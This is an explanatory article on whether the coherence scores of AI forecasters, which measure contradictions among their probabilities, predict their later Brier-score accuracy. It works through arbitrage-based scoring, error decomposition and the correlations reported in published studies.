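# Do coherence scores predict the later accuracy of AI forecasters?

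## Coherence scores, Brier scores and what it means for one to predict the other

An AI forecaster is a language model, together with its prompt, tools and settings, that returns a probability for a question about the future, such as a 70% chance that a central bank will cut its interest rate before June. Researchers can grade these probabilities in two ways. They can wait for the outcomes and measure how far the probabilities were from them, usually with the Brier score. Or they can check the probabilities against one another for contradictions, which gives a coherence score. Coherence scores can be calculated before the outcomes are known, so they would be very useful if they predicted later Brier scores.

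### The Brier score and the wait for outcomes

The Brier score takes its name from Glenn Brier, who published it in a weather journal in 1950. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, give the usual definition, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

BS = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave on question i, and oᵢ is the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For example, a forecaster might give 80% to an event that happens, and 30% and 60% to two events that do not. The squared differences between the probabilities and the outcomes are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average, the Brier score, is about 0.163. Lower scores are better. A forecaster that is certain and right every time scores 0, one that is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one that answers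 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The Brier score squares each forecast's error, so it penalizes confident misses heavily. Li and colleagues point out that forecasts of 55% and 95% amount to the same yes-or-no prediction but receive very different Brier scores, where lower is better. If the event happens, the 95% forecast scores 0.0025 and the 55% forecast scores 0.2025. If it doesn't, the 95% forecast scores 0.9025, about three times the 55% forecast's 0.3025.

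A Brier score also depends on the questions. If only one event in ten happens, a forecaster who answers 10% every time scores 0.09. Li and colleagues therefore compared each model with such a constant forecast. On about 1,500 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the constant forecast scored 0.216, while four Claude models, given only the question and no web search, scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Small differences can matter a lot. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a score of 0.102 for the best model of October 2025. That was 0.017 worse than the score of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, and the institute estimated that the gap represented about a year of progress in language models.

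Nobody can compute a Brier score until the questions resolve, meaning that their outcomes become known. FutureSearch, in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), describes what this means for a company that builds forecasters: a developer who changes a prompt today learns from a live tournament a few months later whether the change helped, and by then the news, the mix of questions and the rival systems have all changed too. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running contest between AI systems and human forecasters, has questions with horizons from a week to ten years. But as Good Judgment, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, observed in the spring of 2026, only a fraction of them had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in the comparison, though the point about horizons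 is hard to dispute.)

Researchers can instead test forecasters on old questions whose answers are already known, a practice called pastcasting. But a language model may have seen the answers in its training data. A model whose training data run to January 2026, for example, could simply recall the result of an election held in 2025. To avoid this, researchers try to keep only questions that resolved after the model's training data end, but that date can be hard to pin down. Li and colleagues treated every question that resolved on or after June 30, 2025 as beyond the Claude models' knowledge. Yet they also list January 2026 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data, so that model may well have read some of the answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) add in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that pastcasting doesn't suit some kinds of question, because there is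 no suitable past to test on. Before 2020, for example, someone testing forecasts about pandemics would have found few useful cases.

### Contradictions as evidence

Paleka and colleagues illustrate the alternative with an American presidential election. A forecaster, asked in separate sessions, gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning. At most one party can win, so the two probabilities should not add up to more than 100%, and the error is clear before the election.

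One way to measure the mistake is to calculate how much the forecaster would be certain to lose by betting at its own probabilities. Suppose each probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, so each ticket costs 60 cents, and the forecaster must trade at these prices. A bettor with no opinion about politics can sell it both tickets for $1.20. If either party wins, the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents. If a third candidate wins, the bettor keeps the full $1.20.

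The rule depends on how the events relate. Forecasts of 40% for each party would be fine, since the missing 20% could belong to the third candidate. But forecasts of 40% for "the Democrats win" and 40% for "the Democrats do not win" would be incoherent, because exactly one of those must come true and the forecasts must therefore add up to 100%. The bettor would buy both tickets for 80 cents and collect $1.

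A set of probabilities is coherent when it obeys the laws of probability. Many papers on AI forecasters call this "consistency". *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on Bruno de Finetti's theorem from the 1930s that probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if no combination of bets priced at those probabilities guarantees a profit. The largest profit a bettor can guarantee therefore works as a coherence score, which is zero for coherent forecasts and grows as the contradictions get worse.

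Andrews and Sarkar fix the total stake at one unit so that the bettor can't increase the profit just by trading more tickets. In the election example, the bettor sells half a ticket on each party, takes in 60 cents and pays out at most 50, which gives a score of 0.10. The score can also be read as a distance. The nearest coherent pair of forecasts is 50% and 50%, and each original forecast is 0.10 away from it. The calculation does not use the election result.

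Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose a general way to test models that outperform people. If a chess engine plays better than any human, people are poorly placed to say whether its judgement of a particular position is wrong. The method is to find groups of inputs whose true answers must stand in a known relation, whatever those answers are, and then look for cases where the model's outputs break that relation. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although nobody can tell which.

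Fluri and colleagues put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and applied four logical checks. The probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 100%. A reworded question must get the same answer. If a quantity can move in only one direction, its forecasts must too, so the predicted men's 100-metre record must never get slower from one year to the next. Conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule, which says that the chance of A given B multiplied by the chance of B equals the chance of B given A multiplied by the chance of A. The researchers measured each violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

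| Logical check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Chance variation between answers, which they measured by asking the identical question four times, accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations they had found with reworded questions. The high figures in the last row of the table are partly due to how they measured violations of Bayes' rule. They took the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of only four percentage points already counts as strong. Both models are also long out of date, so the percentages are not evidence about forecasters in use now.

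Fluri and colleagues could not have shown on these questions that the less coherent model was also the less accurate one, because nearly all of the questions resolved in 2025 or later. Their chess tests offered a mixed hint, since the strength of a chess engine is easy to measure. When they let the engine Leela Chess Zero search eight times as deeply, its contradictions became 3 to 6.6 times rarer. But across engines of different design, they concluded that coherence does not necessarily go along with the standard measures of performance.

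Coherence need not predict accuracy, because a coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Suppose the Republicans win the election in the earlier example. The forecaster that gave each party 60% has a Brier score of 0.26 on the two questions. A rival that gave the Democrats 95% and the Republicans 5% is perfectly coherent but scores 0.9025, which is far worse. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%, whose forecasts contain no contradictions for a bettor to exploit. Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate therefore depends on the forecasters people actually build, and has to be measured.

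### How researchers test the link

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues compared coherence scores with Brier scores for forecasters built from eight language models, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They asked each forecaster groups of logically related questions and computed coherence scores from the answers. The underlying questions had all resolved after every model's training data ended but before September 2024, so the researchers could also compute each forecaster's Brier score. Each forecaster is then a point on a chart, with its Brier score on one axis and its coherence score on the other.

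Lower is better for both coherence scores and Brier scores, so a positive correlation means that more incoherent forecasters tend to be less accurate. A correlation near zero means that coherence scores do not help predict accuracy, and a negative one means that more coherent forecasters tend to be less accurate. ForecastBench now also reports a Brier Index, on which higher is better. Epoch AI explains that it runs from 0% to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess. If more incoherent forecasters were less accurate, coherence scores would correlate negatively with this index.

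Some studies use a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, not their size. For example, three forecasters might have coherence scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11 and Brier scores of 0.17, 0.19 and 0.18. The first forecaster ranks first on both measures, but the other two swap places, so the rank correlation is 0.5. Identical orderings would give 1 and exactly reversed orderings −1. Across 15 language models, Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.9143.

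That figure is very high, but it rests on 15 points. Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 forecasts in all, which makes each model's two scores more precise, but only more forecasters would add points to the chart. The choice of forecasters also matters a great deal, because a few that score badly on both measures can produce an impressive slope by themselves. Paleka and colleagues left out every forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to everything, because including such forecasters would have unfairly favoured their own hypothesis.

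The word "predict" is also somewhat loose here, because in both studies the outcomes already existed when the researchers computed the correlation. They tested whether the coherence score, which does not use outcomes, would have helped someone who had only the forecasts tell which forecasters were more accurate.

### Four claims

"Coherence scores predict accuracy" can mean at least four things:

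1. Across a varied group of forecasters, those with worse coherence scores tend to have worse Brier scores.
2. This remains true once one allows for general capability, the overall ability that a model shows on broad benchmarks outside forecasting.
3. Among forecasters of nearly equal accuracy, the coherence score can pick out the better one.
4. An ordering by coherence on questions about the distant future will match the ordering by Brier score once those questions resolve.

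Evidence for one of these may not support the others. More capable models do better at most things, and Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their correlation. If it explained all of it, a coherence score would be an indirect measure of general capability, and a buyer could use an ordinary benchmark instead.

A strong correlation across a wide range of models is also of little use for choosing among the top forecasters, where most of the interesting choices now lie. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though the human forecasts date from 2024. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares bots with its own professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found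 the professionals ahead of a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

Coherence scores would be most valuable if they predicted accuracy on distant questions, but for now that claim is the hardest to check. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 groups of related questions that resolve in 2028. Researchers can score forecasters' coherence on these questions today, but they can't calculate the Brier scores that could confirm the prediction until the questions resolve. A forecaster with no idea what will happen in 2028 can also answer 50% to every question, which, as Paleka and colleagues note, passes several of the coherence checks.

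## How much forecasting error incoherence adds

Part of the link between coherence and accuracy is arithmetic. We can use the size of the contradiction between two forecasts to calculate an amount of error that the forecaster could have avoided without learning anything more about the world. That amount is usually small. It is harder to tell whether whatever makes forecasts contradictory also makes them inaccurate in other ways.

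### An event and its negation

Suppose a forecaster gives probability a to an event and probability b to its negation. Coherence requires the two to add up to 1, so the contradiction is

e = a + b − 1

A forecast of b for the negation amounts to a forecast of 1 − b for the event itself. The forecaster has therefore given two probabilities for one event, a and 1 − b, and e is the gap between them. Their midpoint is

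m = (a + 1 − b)/2

so the two probabilities are m + e/2 and m − e/2. Let y be the outcome, coded 1 or 0. The mean Brier score of the pair is

½[(m + e/2 − y)² + (m − e/2 − y)²] = (m − y)² + e²/4

When the squares are multiplied out, one contains +e(m − y) and the other −e(m − y), and these cancel.

If a forecaster gives 70% to an event and 50% to its negation, e is 0.2 and m is 0.6. If the event happens, the formula gives a score of 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. Calculating the score directly gives the same result, since the errors are 0.3 and 0.5, and their squares, 0.09 and 0.25, average 0.17. If the event does not happen, the score is 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37.

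The term (m − y)² is the score that forecasts of 60% and 40% would have received. The contradiction adds e²/4 to that score, whatever the outcome. The arbitrage profit for such a pair is half the size of e, or 0.10 in this example, and its square equals the added e²/4.

### Moving to the nearest coherent forecasts

The same thing happens with any set of related events. De Finetti began this line of work using squared errors. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proved a general version for proper scoring rules. These rules, which include the Brier score, give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its honest probability. For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores strictly better in every possible outcome, while no other set matches or beats a coherent one in every outcome.

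With squared errors, the nearest coherent set is always such an improvement, and the gain has a guaranteed minimum. Write f for the list of stated forecasts, g for the nearest coherent list and w for the list of outcomes. Then

‖g − w‖² ≤ ‖f − w‖² − ‖f − g‖²

where the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of squared differences. In words, moving to the nearest coherent forecasts lowers the total squared error by at least the squared distance moved.

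Predd and colleagues give an example in which one event implies another. Suppose a forecaster gives a team a 95% chance of winning a cup but only a 55% chance of reaching the final. The nearest coherent forecasts are 75% for both events. Each forecast moves by 0.20, so the squared distance is 0.08.

| Outcome | Total squared error at 95% and 55% | At 75% and 75% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the final and wins | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.080 |
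| Reaches the final and loses | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.480 |
| Does not reach the final | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.080 |

The proof is geometric. The two forecasts form a point in a square with one axis for each event, and the three possible outcomes are corners of that square. A coherent forecast is an average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, so the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between the three corners. The point f, for 95% and 55%, lies outside this triangle. If g is the point of the triangle nearest to f, the angle at g between the line to f and the line to any outcome must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from g towards that outcome would stay inside the triangle and come closer to f, so g would not be the nearest point. In any triangle with an angle of 90 degrees or more, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other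 two sides. Applying this to the triangle with corners at f, g and the outcome, and rearranging, gives the inequality above.

The argument needs only a convex region (one with no dents or holes) that contains every possible outcome. Dragonevskiy (2026) points out in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that a partial repair is therefore also guaranteed to improve the total score. For example, a forecaster can correct inconsistent probabilities for statements and their negations while leaving subtler contradictions alone.

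The guarantee covers the total error, but single forecasts can get worse. If the 70% and 50% in the first example become 60% and 40% and the event happens, the squared error on the event rises from 0.09 to 0.16, while the error on the negation falls from 0.25 to 0.16. Researchers often write the negations themselves and compute Brier scores only on the original questions, so the correction can worsen the scores they compute. For example, if the true chance is 80% and the forecaster correctly says 80% on the original question but 50% on the negation, averaging 80% with the 50% implied by the negation gives 65%. The expected score on the original question then rises from 0.16 to 0.1825.

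### Small penalties and large errors

Modest contradictions add little to the Brier score because the incoherence, e, is squared. If the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to a total that misses 100% by 10 points (e = 0.1), the pair's Brier score rises by only 0.0025. The total would have to miss 100% by about 26 points to add 0.017, the gap between the best model and superforecasters in October 2025.

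Some current forecasters come close to that. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster built from GPT-5.1 and a news search on ForecastBench questions. Its Brier score was 0.152, and its squared error on negation pairs was 0.047. If that second figure is the average of e², the typical miss was about 22 points and the contradictions added about 0.012 to the pairs' scores. That is roughly 8% of the forecaster's Brier score, though the comparison is loose because the Brier score covers only the original questions. (Moving its forecasts to the nearest coherent ones lowered the Brier score by 2.8%.)

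The rest of the error can be of any size. If the event's true chance is q, the expected score of a pair is

q(1 − q) + (m − q)² + e²/4

The first term is the uncertainty that even a perfect forecaster faces. The second is the error of the midpoint, which comparing the two forecasts cannot reveal. The table shows the calculation for an event with a true chance of 80%.

| Forecasts for the event and its negation | Unavoidable | Midpoint error | Incoherence | Expected score |
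|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 25% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.1625 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.80 |

The only incoherent forecaster here is by far the most accurate. Forecasts are coherent if they fit some probability distribution, but Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that this distribution could be a terrible one.

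A larger set of questions can reveal incoherence in the forecaster that always answers 50%. If exactly one of three candidates must win, its probabilities for them add up to 150%, and changing each to a third lowers its average Brier score from 0.25 to 0.222. The dogmatic forecaster that is certain every stock will rise 150% still passes every check of this kind.

Dragonevskiy trained a small language model with a penalty on arbitrage profit, and half of the runs in the first training experiment went wrong. Some ended with every probability at 50%, while others ended with extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. A larger model without this training had a median arbitrage profit close to zero, but it was nearly certain of almost all its answers.

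Real events can't show how much of a model's error coherence misses, because nobody knows their true chances. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, instead invented 1,000 small worlds, each with a few counted groups of objects and some evidence, so that Bayes' rule gave the exact probability of any event. They asked four systems about the same event in two ways, as a yes-or-no question and as a choice between two options. In one world the true probability was 69.4%, and Jev, a commercial decision service, answered 84% to one form and 97% to the other, an average error of about 21 points. The 13-point gap between the answers means that the average error was at least half of that, 6.5 points. Coherence missed the other 14.6 points, which came from both answers being too high.

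Across the four systems, disagreement accounted for between 11% and 52% of the average error. Jev had a smaller average error than Kev, a small open model (0.19 against 0.29), although Jev's two answers were about three times as far apart. But Kev did much worse on negations, where its probabilities for a statement and its negation missed adding up to 100% by 51 points on average, compared with 9 for Jev. Which of the two looked more coherent therefore depended on the check. These are calculation problems, not forecasts of real events, but they show that answers can agree closely and still share a large error.

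### Noise, bias and missing information

If the direct cost of incoherence is small, a strong correlation between coherence scores and Brier scores needs another explanation. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, offer a useful way to look for one. Their model treats each event as depending on a hidden quantity Z*, the sum of everything that bears on it, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster forms its own reading of that quantity, Z. Three numbers then describe the forecaster:

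- Bias = E[Z] − E[Z*], how far its readings are too high or too low on average.
- Information = Cov(Z, Z*), how closely its readings move with the truth.
- Noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*), the variation in its readings that has nothing to do with the outcome.

They illustrate these with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25%. One who has seen the first toss should say 0% or 50%. A biased forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%. A noisy forecaster mistakes an unrelated coin toss for the first one, and so says 0% or 50% at random. The table also includes the probability of *not* getting two heads, which is not in their example.

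| Forecaster | Expected Brier score | Part due to incoherence (e²/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen the first toss | 0.125 | 0 |
| Knows nothing | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Believes in a 60% coin | 0.1996 | 0 |
| Misled by one unrelated toss, same for both questions | 0.25 | 0 |
| Misled by a new unrelated toss for each question | 0.25 | 0.031 |

Only the last forecaster contradicts itself. Its noise adds 0.0625 to its Brier score, and exactly half of that appears as incoherence. In general, when the noise in the two answers is independent and equally large, half of the added error appears in the gap between the answers and half stays hidden in their midpoint. Each 0.01 of error that moving to the nearest coherent forecasts would remove therefore comes with another 0.01 that would remain, so incoherence can indicate more error than it adds directly. But if the same mistake affects both answers, for example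 because the forecaster misread one news article and used it twice, the coherence check won't detect it.

Noise in this sense can stay the same from one run to the next. When Andrews and Sarkar put each question to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B five times, 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, and averaging the runs improved coherence only modestly. Most of the contradictions came from stable differences between the answers to related questions. Satopää and colleagues also count overconfidence as noise. An event-and-negation check can miss overconfidence completely, because a coherent forecaster that turns every 80% into 95% and every 20% into 5% stays coherent.

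Bias shows up in coherence scores only if it makes related forecasts inconsistent with each other. A forecaster that adds five points to every probability will give an event and its negation a total of 110%, and e²/4 then captures all the error the bias adds. If a forecaster instead overrates one political party by five points and underrates the opposite outcome by the same amount, the two forecasts still add up to 100%, so the bias doesn't show up. In Chen and Li's tests, one version of the small model Qwen3.5-4B gave an event and its negation a total of about 180% on average, which alone added at least 0.16 to its score on those pairs. Reversing the order of "yes" and "no" in the prompt, along with their answer labels, cut the average distance from 100% from 80 points to 44, so much of the bias came from how the question was laid out.

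Larger models have a milder version of the problem. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the probability of an outcome in 60 everyday situations, such as a student passing an exam, and separately for the probability of the opposite outcome. The average sum of the two probabilities ranged from 7.7 points below 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 16.6 points above it for GLM-4.7-flash. Random errors would tend to cancel in an average, so these are systematic biases. Cho and Koshiyama's description of a sum above 100% as optimism is doubtful, because the model could equally be giving too much probability to whatever the question names. A model that overrated success by ten points and underrated failure by ten would also still have a sum of 100%. An offset of 16.6 points would by itself add only about 0.007 to the Brier score.

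Missing information does not by itself make a forecaster incoherent. The forecaster who has seen the first toss and the one who knows nothing are both perfectly coherent, though the first has a much better accuracy score. Coherence scores can reflect information only indirectly, if forecasters that know more also tend to be less noisy.

Human forecasters differ in how noisy they are. Satopää and colleagues fitted their model to forecasts made 30 days before resolution in a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Superforecasters had about a quarter of the noise of untrained individuals (0.28 against 1.02) and nearly twice the information (0.60 against 0.32). Removing noise entirely would have cut the comparison groups' Brier scores by roughly half, while removing bias or supplying the missing information would each have cut them by roughly a quarter. If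 AI forecasters differ in the same way, the less coherent ones should usually be less accurate.

But they need not differ in that way. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B on the same forecasting questions with different scoring rules as the reward. On 965 new questions, the copy trained on the Brier score and the copy trained on a logarithmic score were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.1648 and 0.1653. The Brier-trained copy had improved mainly by extracting more information, while much of the log-trained copy's gain came from lower noise. A score that measures noise but not information would therefore favour the log-trained copy, despite their similar accuracy.

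## Scores from single rules of probability

A 2024 study by Paleka and colleagues was the first to test directly whether coherence scores track the accuracy of language models. It covered fifteen forecasters and ten rules of probability. The forecasters ran on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which newer models have overtaken, so the study is a starting point rather than a guide to current forecasters.

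### Building the related questions

The test begins with ordinary forecasting questions, one set of which the researchers collected from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. They took more than 500 questions that were due to resolve between 1 May and 15 August 2024 and did so, and kept the 242 that GPT-4o judged clear enough. Choosing questions by due date helps avoid a problem described in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The paper found that another research group had used every question that resolved in a certain period, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Such a question can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so a forecaster that knows the question has resolved also knows the answer.

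The second set came from news articles published in July and August 2024. GPT-4o turned 1,019 articles into 221 usable yes-or-no questions. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so the answers to questions based on them tend to be yes. To balance the set, GPT-4o made new questions by changing one or two details in each original. For example, a question about whether Tesla would upgrade the software of 1.5 million vehicles in China became a question about Ford in the United States. Perplexity, an AI search service, then looked up the answers. The researchers dropped the questions it could not answer, which left 2,621, and used 1,000 of these to measure accuracy.

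GPT-4o also wrote the related questions, such as the negation of a question or the combination of two. To avoid absurd combinations, like a question about SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest, a model rated how much sense each pair of questions made together, and the researchers kept the best pairs. Another model call rejected groups whose questions did not have the intended logical relation. For each rule, the finished test had 200 groups from the first set of questions and 300 from the second, or 5,000 groups in all.

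Each forecaster answered every question in a separate query, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another. It received the question, the criteria for resolving it and the relevant dates, but could not search the web.

### The ten checks

Four of the ten logical checks matter most for the results:

- **Negation.** The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%.
- **Paraphrase.** Two wordings of the same question must get the same probability.
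- **Conditional.** The probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, must equal the probability that both happen. A forecaster that gives a 40% chance that inflation falls below 3%, and a 50% chance that the central bank cuts its interest rate if it does, must give 20% to both happening.
- **Chained conditional.** This adds a third event. The probability of A, times that of B given A, times that of C given A and B, must equal the probability that all three happen.

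The others are simple rules about two events, A and B. If A implies B, A can't be more probable than B ("consequence"). The probability of "A and B" must lie within the limits set by the separate probabilities of A and B ("and"), and so must the probability of "A or B" ("or"). The probability of A plus that of B must equal the probability of "A or B" plus that of "A and B" ("and-or"). The probability of "A or B" must equal that of A plus that of B happening without A ("but"). The probability of A must equal the average of its probability if B happens and its probability if B doesn't, weighted by the probability of B ("expected evidence").

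Consequence, "and" and "or" are looser than the rest, because they only set limits. A forecaster can be some way off and still pass.

### Two ways of scoring a violation

Paleka and colleagues let the price move as the bettor trades, whereas Andrews and Sarkar cap the bettor's total stake. Paleka and colleagues treat the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of an automatic bookmaker that pays by a logarithmic rule. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p earns log p − log p₀ if the event happens, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) if it does not. The arbitrage score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee.

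Suppose the forecaster gives a to an event and b to its negation. The bettor moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, choosing p so that the profit is the same whether or not the event happens. That profit is

V(a, b) = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For forecasts of 50% and 60%, the bettor moves the prices to about 45% and 55% and is sure of a profit of about 0.01. For 50% and 51%, the profit is about 0.0001. Making the contradiction ten times smaller makes V about a hundred times smaller, because V grows roughly with the square of the contradiction. When the contradiction is small, V is close to e²/4 divided by m(1 − m). Here e²/4 is the error that the contradiction adds to the Brier score, and m is again the midpoint of the two probabilities that the forecaster has given for the event.

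Dividing by m(1 − m) makes the score more sensitive near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its negation add up to 90%, which also misses 100% by ten points, but they score about 0.057, more than five times as much as forecasts of 50% and 60%. The forecaster has in effect given the event an 11% chance of not happening in one answer and a 1% chance in the other. The researchers counted any group with a score of 0.01 or more as failing the check.

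Their second score, which they call frequentist, starts from a different idea. Imagine a forecaster that runs a good simulation of the world n times and reports how often each event occurs. Its answers would be slightly incoherent by chance, and statisticians know how large such chance errors should be. The frequentist score measures the contradiction in units of that expected error. For negation it is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

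|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.143, which fails the check because it is above the cutoff of 0.129. A forecaster with 400 simulations would exceed that cutoff about once in a hundred times.

The frequentist score grows with the size of the contradiction and the arbitrage score roughly with its square, so the two can rank forecasters differently. Suppose one forecaster always gives 50% and 60%, while another is perfectly coherent nine times out of ten and gives 70% and 70% the tenth time. The first has the worse average frequentist score (0.143 against 0.062), but the second has the worse average arbitrage score (0.017 against 0.010). A few large contradictions can therefore dominate the arbitrage score.

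### Fifteen forecasters

The fifteen forecasters came from nine versions of eight models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview, and the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o. Six of these versions each counted as two forecasters, one replying with only a number and the other writing out its reasoning first.

The researchers removed forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, which left 14 on the market questions and 12 on the news questions. The three Llama models without written reasoning are missing from the news results, presumably because they missed this cutoff. Each correlation is therefore calculated from only 12 or 14 points.

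### The correlations

The table gives the correlation between coherence scores and Brier scores for all ten checks combined and for seven of them separately. A positive figure means more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Market questions, arbitrage | Market questions, frequentist | News questions, arbitrage | News questions, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
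| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Or | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |

The combined score correlated positively with the Brier score on both sets of questions and with both methods. Its correlation was also stronger than that of a typical single check. On market questions, for example, the ten arbitrage correlations average 0.48, while the combined score's is 0.62. Someone choosing a coherence score without knowing any outcomes could not have told which check would work best, so the combined score's correlations, from 0.49 to 0.85, summarize the study more fairly than the best check's 0.92.

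Some single checks predicted accuracy much better than others. Only three of the ten (conditional, chained conditional and "and") had correlations above 0.5 in all four columns. Negation, the most familiar check, predicted accuracy fairly well on market questions but not on news questions, where the more coherent forecasters were if anything slightly less accurate.

The results for o1-mini show how a negation score can mislead. On the news questions, o1-mini failed 52% of the negation checks, compared with 43% for GPT-4o-mini answering without written reasoning, and its average arbitrage score was about twice GPT-4o-mini's. Yet Paleka and colleagues considered o1-mini one of the best reasoning models of its time. With only 12 forecasters, one or two cases like this can change a correlation substantially.

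### Why conditional checks may carry more signal

One reason may be that conditional checks are harder for an uninformed forecaster to pass. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes negation, paraphrase and expected evidence, but it fails the conditional check, because its probability for both events should then be 25%, not 50%. Its arbitrage score on that check is about 0.069, seven times the threshold for failure. A forecaster that moves its answers towards 50% whenever it is unsure will look coherent on negation, but its caution will worsen its Brier score.

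The conditional check can also detect overconfidence, which the negation check misses. Suppose the right answers are 80% for A, 80% for B given A, and 64% for both A and B. An overconfident forecaster that multiplies all log-odds by the factor that turns 80% into 95% gives 95%, 95% and about 77%. These answers are inconsistent, because the first two imply about 90% for both A and B, and their arbitrage score is about 0.033.

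The conditional check compares questions with different content, so a forecaster is less likely to make the same mistake on all of them. The three checks that held up in every column all compare the probability of a joint event directly with the probabilities of its parts. The "and-or" check also includes a joint event, but its correlations were only 0.02 to 0.25, perhaps because too high a probability for "A and B" can offset too low a probability for "A or B".

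A more mundane explanation is that the conditional checks produce more violations. GPT-4o-mini, without written reasoning, failed 88% of the conditional checks on news questions and 85% of the chained ones, but only 10% of the consequence checks. When nearly every group passes a check, forecasters' scores can differ only a little, and chance accounts for much of the difference. For this forecaster, the conditional, chained conditional and "but" checks together made up about two thirds of the combined arbitrage score.

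The study was not designed to separate these explanations. One way to do so would be to add a known amount of overconfidence to the same forecasts and see which checks' scores change.

### How much weight the correlations can bear

The researchers calculated forty correlations for single checks (ten checks, two scores and two sets of questions) and singled out the best ones afterwards, so luck probably inflated the highest, 0.92. Luck alone is not a plausible explanation for it, because if the scores were unrelated to accuracy, fourteen forecasters would almost never produce a correlation that high, even in forty tries. The conditional check had already ranked first on the market questions, so the news questions are a fairer test of it. On the news questions, its correlations fell to 0.71 and 0.69.

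Even the 0.71 correlation is imprecise, since with 12 forecasters its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.91. For the combined arbitrage score on news questions, the correlation is 0.49 and the interval is about −0.12 to 0.83, so that result alone can't rule out a correlation of zero. The −0.36 for negation is also compatible with zero, so it doesn't show that coherence on negations makes forecasters worse. Paleka and colleagues presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, the machine learning conference. In the abstract on the ICLR website, they write that the scores "correlate strongly" with Brier scores. In the published paper's abstract they write only "correlate", which fits the numbers better.

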